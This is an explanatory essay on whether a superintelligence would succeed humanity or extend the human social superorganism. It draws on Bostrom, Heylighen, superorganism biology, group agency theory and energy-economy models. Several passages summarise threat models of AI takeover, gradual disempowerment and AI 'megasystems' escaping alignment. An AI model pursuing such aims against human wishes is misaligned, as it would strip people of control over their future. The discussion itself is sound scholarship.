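# Would a superintelligence succeed humanity or continue the human social superorganism?

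## What "successor" and "continuation" mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers disagree about how it would relate to humanity. On the continuation view, it would be a later stage of the human social system, with people or their institutions as its parts. On the successor view, it would be a distinct entity that comes after humanity and may replace it.

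The first view has the longer history. *The Global Superorganism* (2007), by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, traces the comparison of society to a living body back at least to Aristotle. The founders of sociology, especially Herbert Spencer, built on it. The second view owes most to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The two views came together when computers joined into a worldwide network, which some writers saw as the nervous system society had lacked.

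### Superintelligence, singleton, superorganism

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he denied that they are intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation. The wording in general use comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. It requires the intellect to outdo people "greatly" in nearly every field that matters to anyone.

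*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because with better technology they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. It counts present AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It uses groups for the comparison because one superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies. It would then be hard to say whether it is an individual or a crowd, which matters to the whole dispute.

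Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when more of them join or when they are better organised. The definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* requires that the whole vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom ties this threshold to the early twenty-first century, and he grants that present-day humanity might come close to it by the standards of the Pleistocene. A collective must therefore outperform today's collectives to qualify, although his wording requires a single intellect to outperform only people.

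A singleton is a separate concept, which concerns who is in charge. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. One would expect this argument from the growth of society to come from the continuation side, but Bostrom's work did most to spread the successor view.

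"Superorganism" is a biological term for a system that is made up of organisms and that acts and maintains itself as a unit. The standard example is an ant colony. Some workers forage, others tend the brood or defend the nest, and the queen lays eggs but gives no orders. Foragers follow scent trails that other foragers laid, and through many such local responses the colony feeds itself, defends itself and moves to new nests. Most workers never breed, and a worker alone does not survive long. Biologists have stricter criteria than this, and it is doubtful that human society meets them. Heylighen himself thinks it is closer to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also live on their own. A superorganism need not be very intelligent. An ant colony is one, but it is far from a superintelligence, so anyone who expects human society to become both has to support each claim separately.

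### Five questions in one

People who argue about whether a superintelligence would succeed humanity or continue it are answering at least five different questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

Continuation writers tend to think a superintelligence would be made of people and machines together, while successor writers tend to think it would be made of computers. But a system of many minds could be a kind of society without including any people. Genewein and colleagues, for example, describe a possible "super-collective" of nearly identical AI agents that share everything they learn as they learn it.

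A superintelligence's origin in human society doesn't settle whether it would continue that society or succeed it. Any AI that people build comes out of human society, and one that learns from human writing does so in a strong sense. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that because language models learn from the accumulated output of human social thinking, what moves onto computer chips is social intelligence in a new medium. Even if they are right, this is a claim about ancestry. A society can come from another without being a later stage of it, as the United States came from Britain. Heylighen, making a different point, says that when Britain's colonies in North America and Australia became independent, they were offspring of British society, with its language and customs and a character of their own.

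Another question is whose aims steer the system. It might pursue what its human members want, what a few owners want, or ends of its own. It might also head somewhere nobody chose. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single human or machine agent is the cause. People can be part of a system without having a say in its direction, and a machine with no human parts could still have human welfare as its aim.

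A superintelligence could be "one" in the sense of being one mind or one authority. A world republic would be a single authority over billions of minds, and Bostrom says explicitly that a singleton need not be monolithic. A perfectly unified AI would not be a singleton if it shared the planet with rivals as strong as itself, as it might. The same hardware could also support one mind or many. Bostrom contrasts an internet that serves as the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with one that acts as a "virtual skull" around a single emerging intellect.

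Another question is whether people and what they value would persist. People might live on while everything they care about loses its influence on events, or their languages, laws and art might outlast them. People could also become useless without disappearing. Genewein and colleagues consider a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They prefer their other definition, partly because people would still be needed to get results from the system that people find worthwhile. That is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the system keeps producing things for people.

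### Three futures

Three imagined futures show how the answers can combine.

In the human–machine network, people, firms and computers grow so dependent on one another that together they solve problems and act as one. This is the idea behind the phrase "global brain". In the single-AI future, a developer builds one system that learns to plan, acquire resources and act without human help. In the automated economy, firms and governments hand one task after another to AI because it is cheaper or better, until markets, ministries and media run with hardly any human contribution. This happens without any machine seizing anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process in the title of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*.

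| | Human–machine network | Single AI | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it made of? | People, organisations and machines | Computers, perhaps running millions of copies | Firms, states and markets, with AI in place of staff |
| What produced it? | The growth of trade and communication | Deliberate engineering, later perhaps by the AI itself | Ordinary competition, one replacement at a time |
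| Whose aims steer it? | Its members', if all goes well | Its own | Nobody's in particular |
| One or many? | One system, many minds | One mind, and a singleton if nothing can stop it | Many AI systems and many institutions |
| Do people and their values persist? | Yes, as working parts | Only if the AI's aims allow it | Institutions do; people may lose influence and then more |

The network seems to count as continuation in every respect except its aims, where continuity is only a hope. Heylighen expects the superorganism to bring more freedom and diversity. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) agrees that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, but she is much less optimistic. She worries that separate commercial AI services may organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual techniques for keeping an AI's behaviour in line with human wishes. People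 would then lose control of the network while still being part of it.

A single AI, the standard picture of a successor, need not end anything people care about. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine that only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that the inhabitants barely notice it from day to day. This is a succession in composition and authority, but on the last question it is nearly complete continuity, provided the machine actually has those aims and keeps them.

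The automated economy is hard to classify. Imagine a shipping company that keeps the same name, charter, debts and tax number throughout the change. One year its last human employee leaves, and some years later its last human customer does, because the goods now go from automated mines to automated factories that build computing centres. In what it is made of, the company is the same institution without its human parts. Its origin is also continuous, since each step was a sensible business decision. There are as many firms and governments as before. On these questions the automated economy is a continuation, and ordinary statistics could give the same impression. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such an economy could show rapid GDP growth while almost all of its activity served AI operations. On the remaining two questions it is a succession, because human wants no longer steer the system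 and any people who remain live on whatever it happens to leave them.

This raises a problem for the definition of the continuation view, which refers to "people or their institutions". If institutions are enough, the empty shipping company counts as humanity continuing. Anyone who thinks people are required has to explain what would keep them in the system once it can run without them. The network future alone doesn't provide a reason they would stay, because replacing its human nodes one at a time would turn it into the automated economy. Evans and colleagues insist that humans remain in the loop of their mixed society, though they also expect most of its minds to be non-biological.

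### Who holds what

Global-brain theorists hold the fullest form of the continuation view. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) argues that the coming superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts on the internet, not housed in a single AI system. Evans and colleagues defend a looser version, in which intelligence grows "like a city" out of billions of people and even more AI agents, with no single mind over it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Evans's co-authors, goes further in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. He holds that humanity is already collectively superintelligent and that AI is the latest of a few evolutionary mergers.

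The separate-agent camp expects an AI with aims of its own. Its central worry, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it, is that such systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence, and the power to act on them. The gradual-disempowerment camp, led by Kulveit and colleagues, thinks people can lose their place without any takeover. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes these scenarios from older ones in which AI seizes power suddenly. AI successionists hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, so they disagree with the other camps mainly about value.

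Some writers belong to two camps. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and early advocate of the global brain, predicts in *Creating Internet Intelligence* that human evolution will fuse with the Web's, and that this will make the human race "as we know it" obsolete.

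## Whether human society is a superorganism

The continuation view starts from the claim that human society is already one living thing. If it isn't, a superintelligence might still grow out of society, but not the way a brain grows in an embryo. Heylighen has developed this claim in unusual detail, and his 2007 model begins with a new definition of life.

### A network that makes its own parts

The definition comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and so separates itself from its surroundings. The chemical reactions in a living cell, for example, make and replace the molecules that carry them out.

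The definition leaves out reproduction, which helps Heylighen because societies rarely have offspring. He argues that reproduction doesn't belong in a definition of life, since crystals and computer viruses copy themselves without being alive, and a person without children is still alive. His argument does require society to make its own parts, which he takes to include all people and everything they have made, from roads to books. People use tools to raise more people and to make more tools. Any chain of production eventually leads back to where it started. For example, a steelworks needs ore, the mine needs drills, and the drill-maker needs steel.

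Matter and energy can flow in and out of an autopoietic system, but its organisation must be closed, meaning that the system makes all its own components and takes only raw material from the environment. Most social systems fail this test. A country makes most of what it needs but imports some machines, people and knowledge, and a firm or a family depends on outsiders far more. Heylighen concludes that only global society as a whole is closed enough to qualify. He thinks this could settle a long dispute between theorists who call various social systems autopoietic and Maturana and Varela, who reserve the word for biological organisms.

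Maturana and Varela also required a system to produce its own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane. Global society has no membrane, so Heylighen relaxes the requirement. The atmosphere protects society from cosmic rays and meteorites, and the Earth's crust protects it from the heat below. He compares society to a hermit crab, which should not be faulted for using an empty shell instead of growing one. He adds that an organism also separates insiders from outsiders through its immune system, and that the police, the courts and the army do this for society.

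The crab comparison gives Heylighen little support, because a crab in a borrowed shell still has a skin it grew itself. The comparison of police forces and armies to an immune system is weaker still. They belong to states, which by his own argument are not organisms. Armies also exist largely to fight other armies, and an animal whose immune cells fought each other would be gravely ill.

Heylighen allows that closure comes in degrees. Society still depends on trees, and on fossil fuels that plants made millions of years ago, just as animals depend on food that other organisms have built up. A harder problem is that isolation can produce closure as easily as integration can. For centuries the few thousand inhabitants of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) made all their own tools and houses and had children among themselves, with little or no outside contact. By the closure test, their society was a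 complete organism until foreign ships began to trade there. Global society passes the same test partly because it has no outside society to trade with.

Heylighen then compares how animals and societies process matter and energy, using a list of functions that the systems theorist James Grier Miller published in 1978.

| Function | Animal body | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in | Eating, drinking, inhaling | Mining, harvesting, pumping |
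| Converting | Digestive system, lungs | Refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing | Circulatory system | Transport networks |
| Producing | Stem cells | Factories, builders |
| Expelling | Excretion, exhaling | Sewers, waste disposal, smokestacks |
| Storing | Fat, bones | Warehouses, containers |
| Supporting | Skeleton | Buildings, bridges |
| Moving | Muscles | Engines, people, animals |

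Crude oil illustrates many of the functions in this table. Wells take it in, refineries convert it, pipelines distribute it, tanks store it, engines burn it and exhaust pipes expel what is left. A function need not have its own organ, and in the body the immune system does not. Heylighen grants that society as a whole hardly needs a skeleton. He has a similar table for information, which leads to his forecast of a global brain.

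Miller's list fits society well, but this doesn't show that society is an organism. Miller also applied the list to organs and communities, which Heylighen does not count as organisms because they are not closed. The case that society is an organism therefore depends entirely on whether society is closed.

Heylighen cares less about whether society strictly is a superorganism than about how far it is useful to model it as one. That is a reasonable standard for a model, but the continuation view requires society to really be a superorganism, because a superintelligence can't be a later stage of an organism that exists only in a model. Even for ants, biologists who compared the anatomy and physiology of colonies with those of bodies produced insightful descriptions but no new testable predictions, according to *Superorganismal anisogamy*.

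### What biologists ask of a superorganism

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler brought the idea of the superorganism into the study of ants in the early twentieth century. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* reprints a passage in which he could find no purpose in a colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce other colonies of the same kind. *Revising the Superorganism* adds that he also reasoned that a colony acts as a unit, develops over time, and doesn't merge with others once it has formed. His most important reason was that in some species the colony is the unit that reproduces, whereas Heylighen's definition leaves out reproduction.

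Current definitions are stricter. *Superorganismal anisogamy* defines a superorganism as a society whose breeding and non-breeding castes depend on one another and have irreversibly different bodies. Queens and males correspond to an animal's reproductive tissue, and workers to the rest of its body. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* summarises the framework of the evolutionary biologist Jacobus Boomsma, in which a society becomes a superorganism when its workers' bodies permanently commit them to their role. Boomsma also holds that only organisms and superorganisms have group-level adaptations, meaning traits that evolved because they benefited the group.

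Sterility matters so much because it reduces conflict within the colony. A worker that can't breed can pass on her genes only through her relatives, so she has little to gain by cheating the colony. *Understanding tumor heterogeneity as functional compartments* gives the general rule that a group becomes an organism at a higher level when its members' conflicts end or become weak enough. Colonies then compete as wholes. Those that forage and defend themselves better start more new colonies, and over many generations natural selection fits the workers' behaviour to the colony's needs.

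Human society fails the caste test. Nobody is born with a worker's body, and a soldier can become a nurse and have children. But society might be turning into a superorganism, and *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) gives figures that support this. Carmel looked in human society for changes that accompanied earlier transitions in individuality, the evolutionary events in which independent units, such as cells, became parts of a new whole. In those transitions, groups grew enormously, and their members specialised and lost the ability to live apart from the group.

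Human history shows all of these. The largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Stone Age societies had two to four occupations, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and a current American list has 5,412. A few hunter-gatherers could leave their band and start another. Carmel thinks city-dwellers have been almost unable to do this since the first cities arose, because no small group has all the skills it would need.

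This last point goes against Heylighen's comparison of humanity to a sponge, because sponge cells can live alone and most people in rich countries can't. In a 1996 parody in *Wired*, David Williams joked that Bill Gates would be dead in four days if dropped in the veldt. Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* quotes the parody.

However, Carmel's measures track complexity and don't show whether conflict has fallen or whether selection acts on whole societies. Carmel acknowledges that people can change occupation, and that nobody has data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. The size figures record only each new high and leave out collapses, which matter here because people can outlive their society. When the western Roman Empire broke up, most of its people carried on in smaller societies, whereas an animal's cells die with it. People depend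 on having some society, but that is a much weaker dependence than a worker ant's on her own colony.

### Heylighen's earlier answer

Twelve years before Heylighen published his model, he and the psychologist Donald Campbell answered no to the same question in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995). They were responding to the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, who regarded society as a super-organism and expected people's nervous systems to be joined together one day.

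Their argument starts from the fact that similar organisms need the same things. Trees in a forest, for example, compete for light. Each grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade, and in the end all of them get about as much light as before, but they have used more energy and are at more risk from the wind. A tree that stopped growing would be left in the shade. A group whose members competed less would do better, but a member that cheated would do better still, so cheats spread and cooperation gradually breaks down.

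Ants escape this trap because they share what Heylighen and Campbell call a control. Members of a colony are genetically very similar, and sterile workers can't pass on a gene for rebellion. Some conflict remains even in insect colonies. When a beehive loses its queen, workers that had been sterile begin competing to breed. People can all breed, so genetic competition among them never stops, and they have to rely on culture to keep them cooperating, as sterility does for ants. People tend to copy the majority, which makes a group more alike, and groups with helpful customs tend to replace groups without them. But beliefs change as they pass from person to person, and loyalty to one group usually brings hostility to others, so humans remain a "profoundly ambivalent social animal".

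Human societies therefore rely on several imperfect restraints. Neighbours punish cheats, but only where people know one another. Conscience and religion work when nobody is watching, but they weaken as beliefs diversify. Laws also restrain strangers, but the police can't watch everyone. Markets make greed unprofitable, but they need law to enforce contracts, and they have arms races of their own, as when soft-drink companies spend ever more on advertising. These restraints can also conflict, so that a person faces different demands from religion, employer, friends and government.

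The argument is most damaging at the level of the whole world. Firms go bankrupt, and city-states and nations have competed with one another, so selection can act on each of these as a unit. Heylighen and Campbell saw no comparable process for humanity as a whole, since there is only one humanity. They add that a threat from outsiders is a powerful stimulus to solidarity, and humanity has no outsiders. An animal's organs work together because ancestors whose organs worked together badly left fewer descendants. No global society has ever competed with another, so there is no similar reason to expect the parts of this one to work together to keep it alive.

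On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen summarizes the paper as saying that humanity "cannot yet be seen as a superorganism". He is more hopeful in the site's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, which grants that people are still far more independent than ants or cells but describes the superorganism as apparently turning "from a metaphor into a reality". The 2007 model still describes people as genetically ambivalent towards society. It doesn't refute the earlier objections, but adopts a test, autopoiesis, that requires neither an end to conflict nor selection among societies. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about what to call a superorganism.

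### Farming and the loss of independence

In *The Economic Origins of Ultrasociality* (2016), the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall drew a closer parallel with insects. Some ants and termites farm fungus, much as people farm grain, and all these species live in very large groups with an elaborate division of labour. Gowdy and Krall argued that farming caused this by favouring groups that were larger, more specialised and better at managing food production. In their account, those groups spread at the expense of others, while their members lost much of their autonomy.

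Krall (2023), in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, describes how the mechanism works in humans. Harvests are uncertain and grain can be stored, so farmers try to grow as much as they can every year. In good years the surplus feeds people who don't farm, their work extends the division of labour, and the population grows and needs more grain. About 6 to 10 million people were alive when this began, and in Krall's account each of them knew how to live off the land. Krall now says explicitly that no humans are superorganisms in the way insects are, but that most of humanity became an "economic superorganism", a term that describes how a species organises its material life, not its biology.

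Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) replied to Gowdy and Krall that the evidence better fits a "biological market", in which individuals choose whom to cooperate with. A large society offers more partners, so people can benefit from joining it without any need for selection among groups. They also argued that many of the harms Gowdy and Krall describe, such as patriarchy, make life worse without reducing evolutionary fitness, which depends on how many descendants a person leaves. The main difference from insects is that a peasant with a miserable life may still have many children, whereas a worker ant has given up breeding.

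Population growth is consistent with both accounts. Gowdy and Krall can take it as a sign that farming groups succeeded, but it also means that the average farmer left more descendants than were needed to replace the previous generation. If Sheskin and colleagues are right, large societies hold together because membership has benefited individuals, which is close to the opposite of what holds an ant colony together. Krall could be right under either account that the economy is hard to leave or steer.

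### Groups that judge and act

A group can act as one without being an organism, as when a company signs a contract or a state declares war. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent in its own right if it has a view of how things are and aims for how they should be, and reliably acts on that view to achieve those aims. This is difficult because a group can contradict itself even if none of its members do.

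Suppose the three members of a fishing cooperative's board have to decide whether to close the fishery for a season. They agree that they should close it if and only if fish stocks are shrinking and a closed season would restore them. They vote as follows.

| | Are stocks shrinking? | Would a closed season restore them? | Close the fishery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skipper | Yes | No | No |
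| Treasurer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. The treasurer, for example, thinks a closed season would work if stocks ever did shrink. But the board holds, by two votes to one on each question, that stocks are shrinking, that a closed season would restore them, and that there should not be one. The board can't use its own views to defend this decision.

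A better way of counting votes won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on linked questions if it meets three modest conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, give each member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, based only on members' opinions about that question.

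So a group can't always decide every question by majority vote and remain consistent. If the board voted only on the two factual questions and let the answers settle the rest, it would close the fishery, although two of its three members oppose closing it. In this sense, a group agent's judgements are not reducible to those of its members. The board needs only its members, a rule, and somebody to notice when its decisions are inconsistent, not an extra mind.

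Many firms and states have this equipment. They have boards or cabinets, written records, and courts that hold them to what they said before. Humanity as a whole has very little of it. The United Nations General Assembly votes on a wide range of questions, but most of its resolutions don't bind governments. In 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold global warming well below 2°C. In the same decision they recorded that their pledges so far fell short of that aim, but went ahead with them. This was the fishing board's predicament on a larger scale, and nobody had the authority to resolve it, although governments agreed to revisit their pledges every five years.

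The eradication of smallpox in the 1970s is a better case for humanity as an agent. Rival powers backed one plan, which was revised after setbacks and succeeded. But the agent was arguably the World Health Organization, working with governments' consent on a problem that almost everyone wanted to solve. Humanity may be able to act as one on a particular issue if it builds an organisation for the purpose, but that falls short of having aims in general.

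According to Heylighen and Campbell, the control theorist William Powers rejected the idea that human society is a superorganism. He argued that control requires a goal, a way of sensing the current state, a comparison between the two and a means of acting on the difference, and that nothing above the level of the individual has all of these. Heylighen and Campbell thought this too strict, because laws, morals and markets do steer people towards what is good for the group. But people's behaviour can be constrained without society having a goal, as when competition stops a baker from overcharging.

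In 2007, Heylighen described the market as a control system whose goal is to satisfy demand, even though nobody is in charge of it. He argued that when prices rise slightly, producers respond strongly, which corrects the shortage. In 1995, he and Campbell had said that the market's response is usually weaker than the disturbance, so prices drift and never return to a fixed target. Which description is right may vary from one market to another. Even a market that corrected every shortage would lack the consistent judgements that List and Pettit require, since it would supply the same town with both coal, which contributes to rising seas, and sea walls to hold them back.

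Firms and states can act as agents and compete as units, but they are not closed in Heylighen's sense. Global society is more or less closed, but it can barely act as an agent and is not subject to selection. This mismatch is awkward for the continuation view.

### What the analogy licenses

Comparing society to an organism supports some inferences even if society is not alive. A society with thousands of occupations depends on many specialised parts, so damage can spread through it as it does through a body. If refineries stop, lorries run out of fuel and cities run short of food. It also makes sense to ask where a society gets its energy and where its waste goes, as one would ask about an animal.

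The analogy between society and a developing organism gives no reason to expect society to grow a brain. An embryo reliably grows one because it descends from a long line of embryos that did, whereas global society has no ancestors whose development it could repeat. Trade and communication might still produce a single intelligence, but the evidence for that has to come from trade and communication themselves.

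The analogy also does not guarantee people a place in the system. Heylighen counts both people and artefacts as components, and he requires only that the components keep producing one another. A fully automated economy would therefore still pass his test with no people left in it. His table lists people, engines and animals as society's muscles, and engines have already replaced the animals in much of the world.

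## How consumption and infrastructure could build a machine nobody planned

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, people argued that industry would produce humanity's heirs. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life developing far faster than animals or plants. Later writers discussed trade, oil, capital and computer chips instead of steam engines, but they kept his main idea that people who are only earning a living or buying what they want can together build something none of them intended.

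### Butler's machines and Pawlowski's Leviathan

In Butler's letter, people keep making the machines that serve them well and stop making the others, so usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Watches, he writes, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. The little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe was once a broad, flat foot that kept the hot pipe from marking the table, but it shrank as people stopped needing it.

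Each inventor improves one device and nobody plans the whole, yet Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would live on as the machines' servants, feeding, repairing and building them. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to reproduce. That protection would last only until machines could build machines without help, and he saw that people had strong reasons to make this happen. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. The letter is partly a joke, and this last step is a trick, since any society that keeps its machines would count as evidence for the theory.

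His novel *Erewhon* (1872) has a longer version, which he attributes to a scholar in an imaginary country. The scholar persuaded his fellow citizens to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The scholar answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without people by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. A second scholar disagrees and regards machines as extra limbs, so that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. The two scholars were arguing about succession and continuation more than ninety years before Good wrote about machines cleverer than people.

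*Voyage au pays de la quatrième dimension*, a 1912 novel by the French humorist Gaston de Pawlowski, is a history of the future. SF Encyclopedia's *de Pawlowski, Gaston* describes one of its eras, called Leviathan, as a time when something like a hive mind has absorbed humanity. According to the writer Thomas Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, people in the novel cooperate and trade for their own ends, and their network of exchange gradually turns into an organism that uses them as its cells. They built machines to serve themselves, but they increasingly seem to exist to fuel the machines. Nobody notices the change, and the organism takes over the world without being conscious.

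Butler imagined machines with serene and superior minds, whereas Pawlowski's Leviathan rules without a mind. Most modern versions of the argument are closer to Pawlowski's.

### Surplus, money and oil

Nate Hagens (2019) gives the most detailed modern account in *Economics for the Future*. He starts from the view that people seek the feelings that served their ancestors well, such as comfort, excitement and status. The brain has no signal for having won enough status. Status is also relative, so a neighbour's new car makes one's own look old. He takes from Gowdy and Krall the idea that farming organised groups around a surplus, which people once counted in grain and now count in money.

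Money matters in this account because it is a claim on energy. Banks create money by lending, and they can do so even when the energy supply hasn't grown. Debt therefore lets people use energy now that they would otherwise have used later. Hagens thinks this commits the economy to growth, because borrowers have to repay more than they received. But Tim Jackson and Peter Victor, in *Does credit create a 'growth imperative'?* (2015), modelled an economy with interest-bearing debt and found that it could stay the same size, since lenders can spend the interest they earn.

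His point about fossil fuel is stronger. A barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work and a labourer about 0.6 in a day, so one barrel replaces more than eleven years of labour, or about four and a half if human bodies use energy more efficiently. Hagens also compares ways of milking a cow. Milking by hand takes 120 hours a year. A fully automated dairy needs 12 hours of human work plus 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost $150 at his price of five cents each. The farmer pays about $1.40 in electricity for each hour of labour saved, which is a reason to buy the machine with or without a theory of progress.

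Hagens compares the result to a flock of starlings. Each bird copies its neighbours, avoids crowding them and flies towards the centre, and together thousands of birds make patterns that none of them intends. People, he suggests, follow rules nearly as simple. They work with others to earn a financial surplus, do what their culture approves of, and spend the surplus on comfort and fun. When more than seven billion people do this, they form a "superorganism" that runs on 17 trillion watts. He calls it mindless and compares it to an amoeba. He also addresses a possibility relevant to the continuation view: "In principle a superorganism could be super intelligent but ours is not."

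Hagens isn't entirely consistent about this, since the same paper credits the superorganism with "survival instincts" that override those of its members. A simpler explanation for why economies resist shrinking is that people lose their jobs and homes in a recession, and they vote against governments that let it happen. Hagens also overstates how closely energy use and economic output are linked. He reports a correlation of 99.4 per cent, but two quantities that both rise for decades will usually be highly correlated, whether or not one drives the other. By his own figures, the energy used per dollar of world output fell from 11 megajoules in 1965 to 8 in 2012.

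Hagens's forecast is a bigger problem for the idea that the superorganism could produce a superintelligence. He expects cheap fuel and easy credit to run out, and the economy to contract. In a later talk for his podcast, The Great Simplification, he said that the superorganism only reacts to prices and profits, cannot anticipate anything, and is "not our destiny". On this account, the superorganism would run short of energy before it produced a superintelligence.

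*Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) is a recorded conversation between Hagens and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on global risks. Hagens compares AI to the turbo button in a video game. AI makes production more efficient, and efficiency can increase the total use of a resource by making it cheaper to use. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

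Schmachtenberger adds competition between groups. He imagines a people who refuse to plough because it would mean castrating and beating an animal whose spirit they revere. They grow less food than their neighbours, have fewer children and eventually lose a war. A technology that gives such an advantage becomes "obligate", meaning that groups without it or something comparable lose. The physicist Tom Murphy extends this argument to fire, science, fossil fuels and markets in Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives*. He compares humanity to a child on an amusement-park ride whose steering wheel does nothing. He still thinks people might learn to steer, now that they can understand the ride.

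### Garrett's constant

Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, has tried to turn the comparison between an economy and a growing body into physics. In *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012) he states the relation

a = λC

where *a* is the rate at which the world uses energy and *C* is the value of everything the world economy has ever produced, adjusted for inflation and added up over all of history. The constant λ (lambda) is the power that goes with each unit of this accumulated value. *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) puts it at 7.1 watts per thousand dollars, in dollars of 2005.

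The idea is that past production never quite disappears. Ancient Greek fig trees are long dead, but Greek mathematics and politics are still in use, and people burn fuel to maintain the world that grew out of them. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022), in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, tested the relation between energy use and accumulated production on data from 1970 to 2019. Energy use grew 2.8-fold and accumulated production 2.7-fold. Annual production grew 4.5-fold and the stock of physical capital 7.9-fold, so neither stayed in a fixed ratio to energy use.

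In 2019 the world used 609 exajoules of energy, an average of 19.3 trillion watts, and accumulated production was 3,547 trillion dollars. That is about 5.4 watts per thousand 2019 dollars, roughly the power of a small LED bulb. Garrett and colleagues express the constant as the inverse ratio, which averages 5.50 trillion dollars for each exajoule used per year. At that average, 609 exajoules would correspond to 3,350 trillion dollars, so the actual total was about 6 per cent higher.

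The relation has an odd consequence. *C* grows each year by exactly that year's output, *Y*, so if λ is constant then

Y = (1/λ) × da/dt

and output depends on how fast energy use is rising, instead of on how much energy the world uses. World output in 2019 was about 85 trillion dollars. Merely to repeat it every year, the world would have to use about 15 exajoules more each year than the year before, an increase of 2.5 per cent on the 2019 level. If energy use stopped growing, real output would fall to zero. Garrett and colleagues accept this and suggest that inflation would cancel out whatever people still appeared to produce.

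World energy use fell in 2009 and again in 2020, and output dropped by a few per cent at most. Garrett and colleagues say their relation can explain only long periods, not single years. But when they compare ten-year averages of output and growth in energy use, the uncertainty is more than a third of the value, which is a lot for a physical constant.

The model had critics from the start. *Climatic Change*, which published Garrett's first paper on it, also published hostile commentaries. In the University of Utah's *Criticisms from Climatic Change*, he complains that new editors had solicited them without telling him. One commentary, *Psychohistory revisited* by Cullenward, Schipper and colleagues (2011), takes its title from the fictional science that Isaac Asimov's scholars use to predict the fate of civilisations.

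Hanley (2025), in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, raises a more specific objection. Garrett borrowed the mathematics from the growth of snowflakes, which grow by one unchanging mechanism, whereas λ is an average over some 359 million firms that keep changing their methods. This isn't decisive, because an average can hold steady while everything in it changes, as the temperature of a gas can while its molecules change speed. Hanley's analysis of the data is more damaging. He added up the annual output figures supplied with the 2022 paper and found that the ratio of accumulated production to energy use has drifted upwards since 1970. When estimates going back to 14,000 BCE are included, 1970 looks like a temporary low point. He is mistaken, however, that the model divides by zero when energy use stops growing, because the equation only multiplies by zero.

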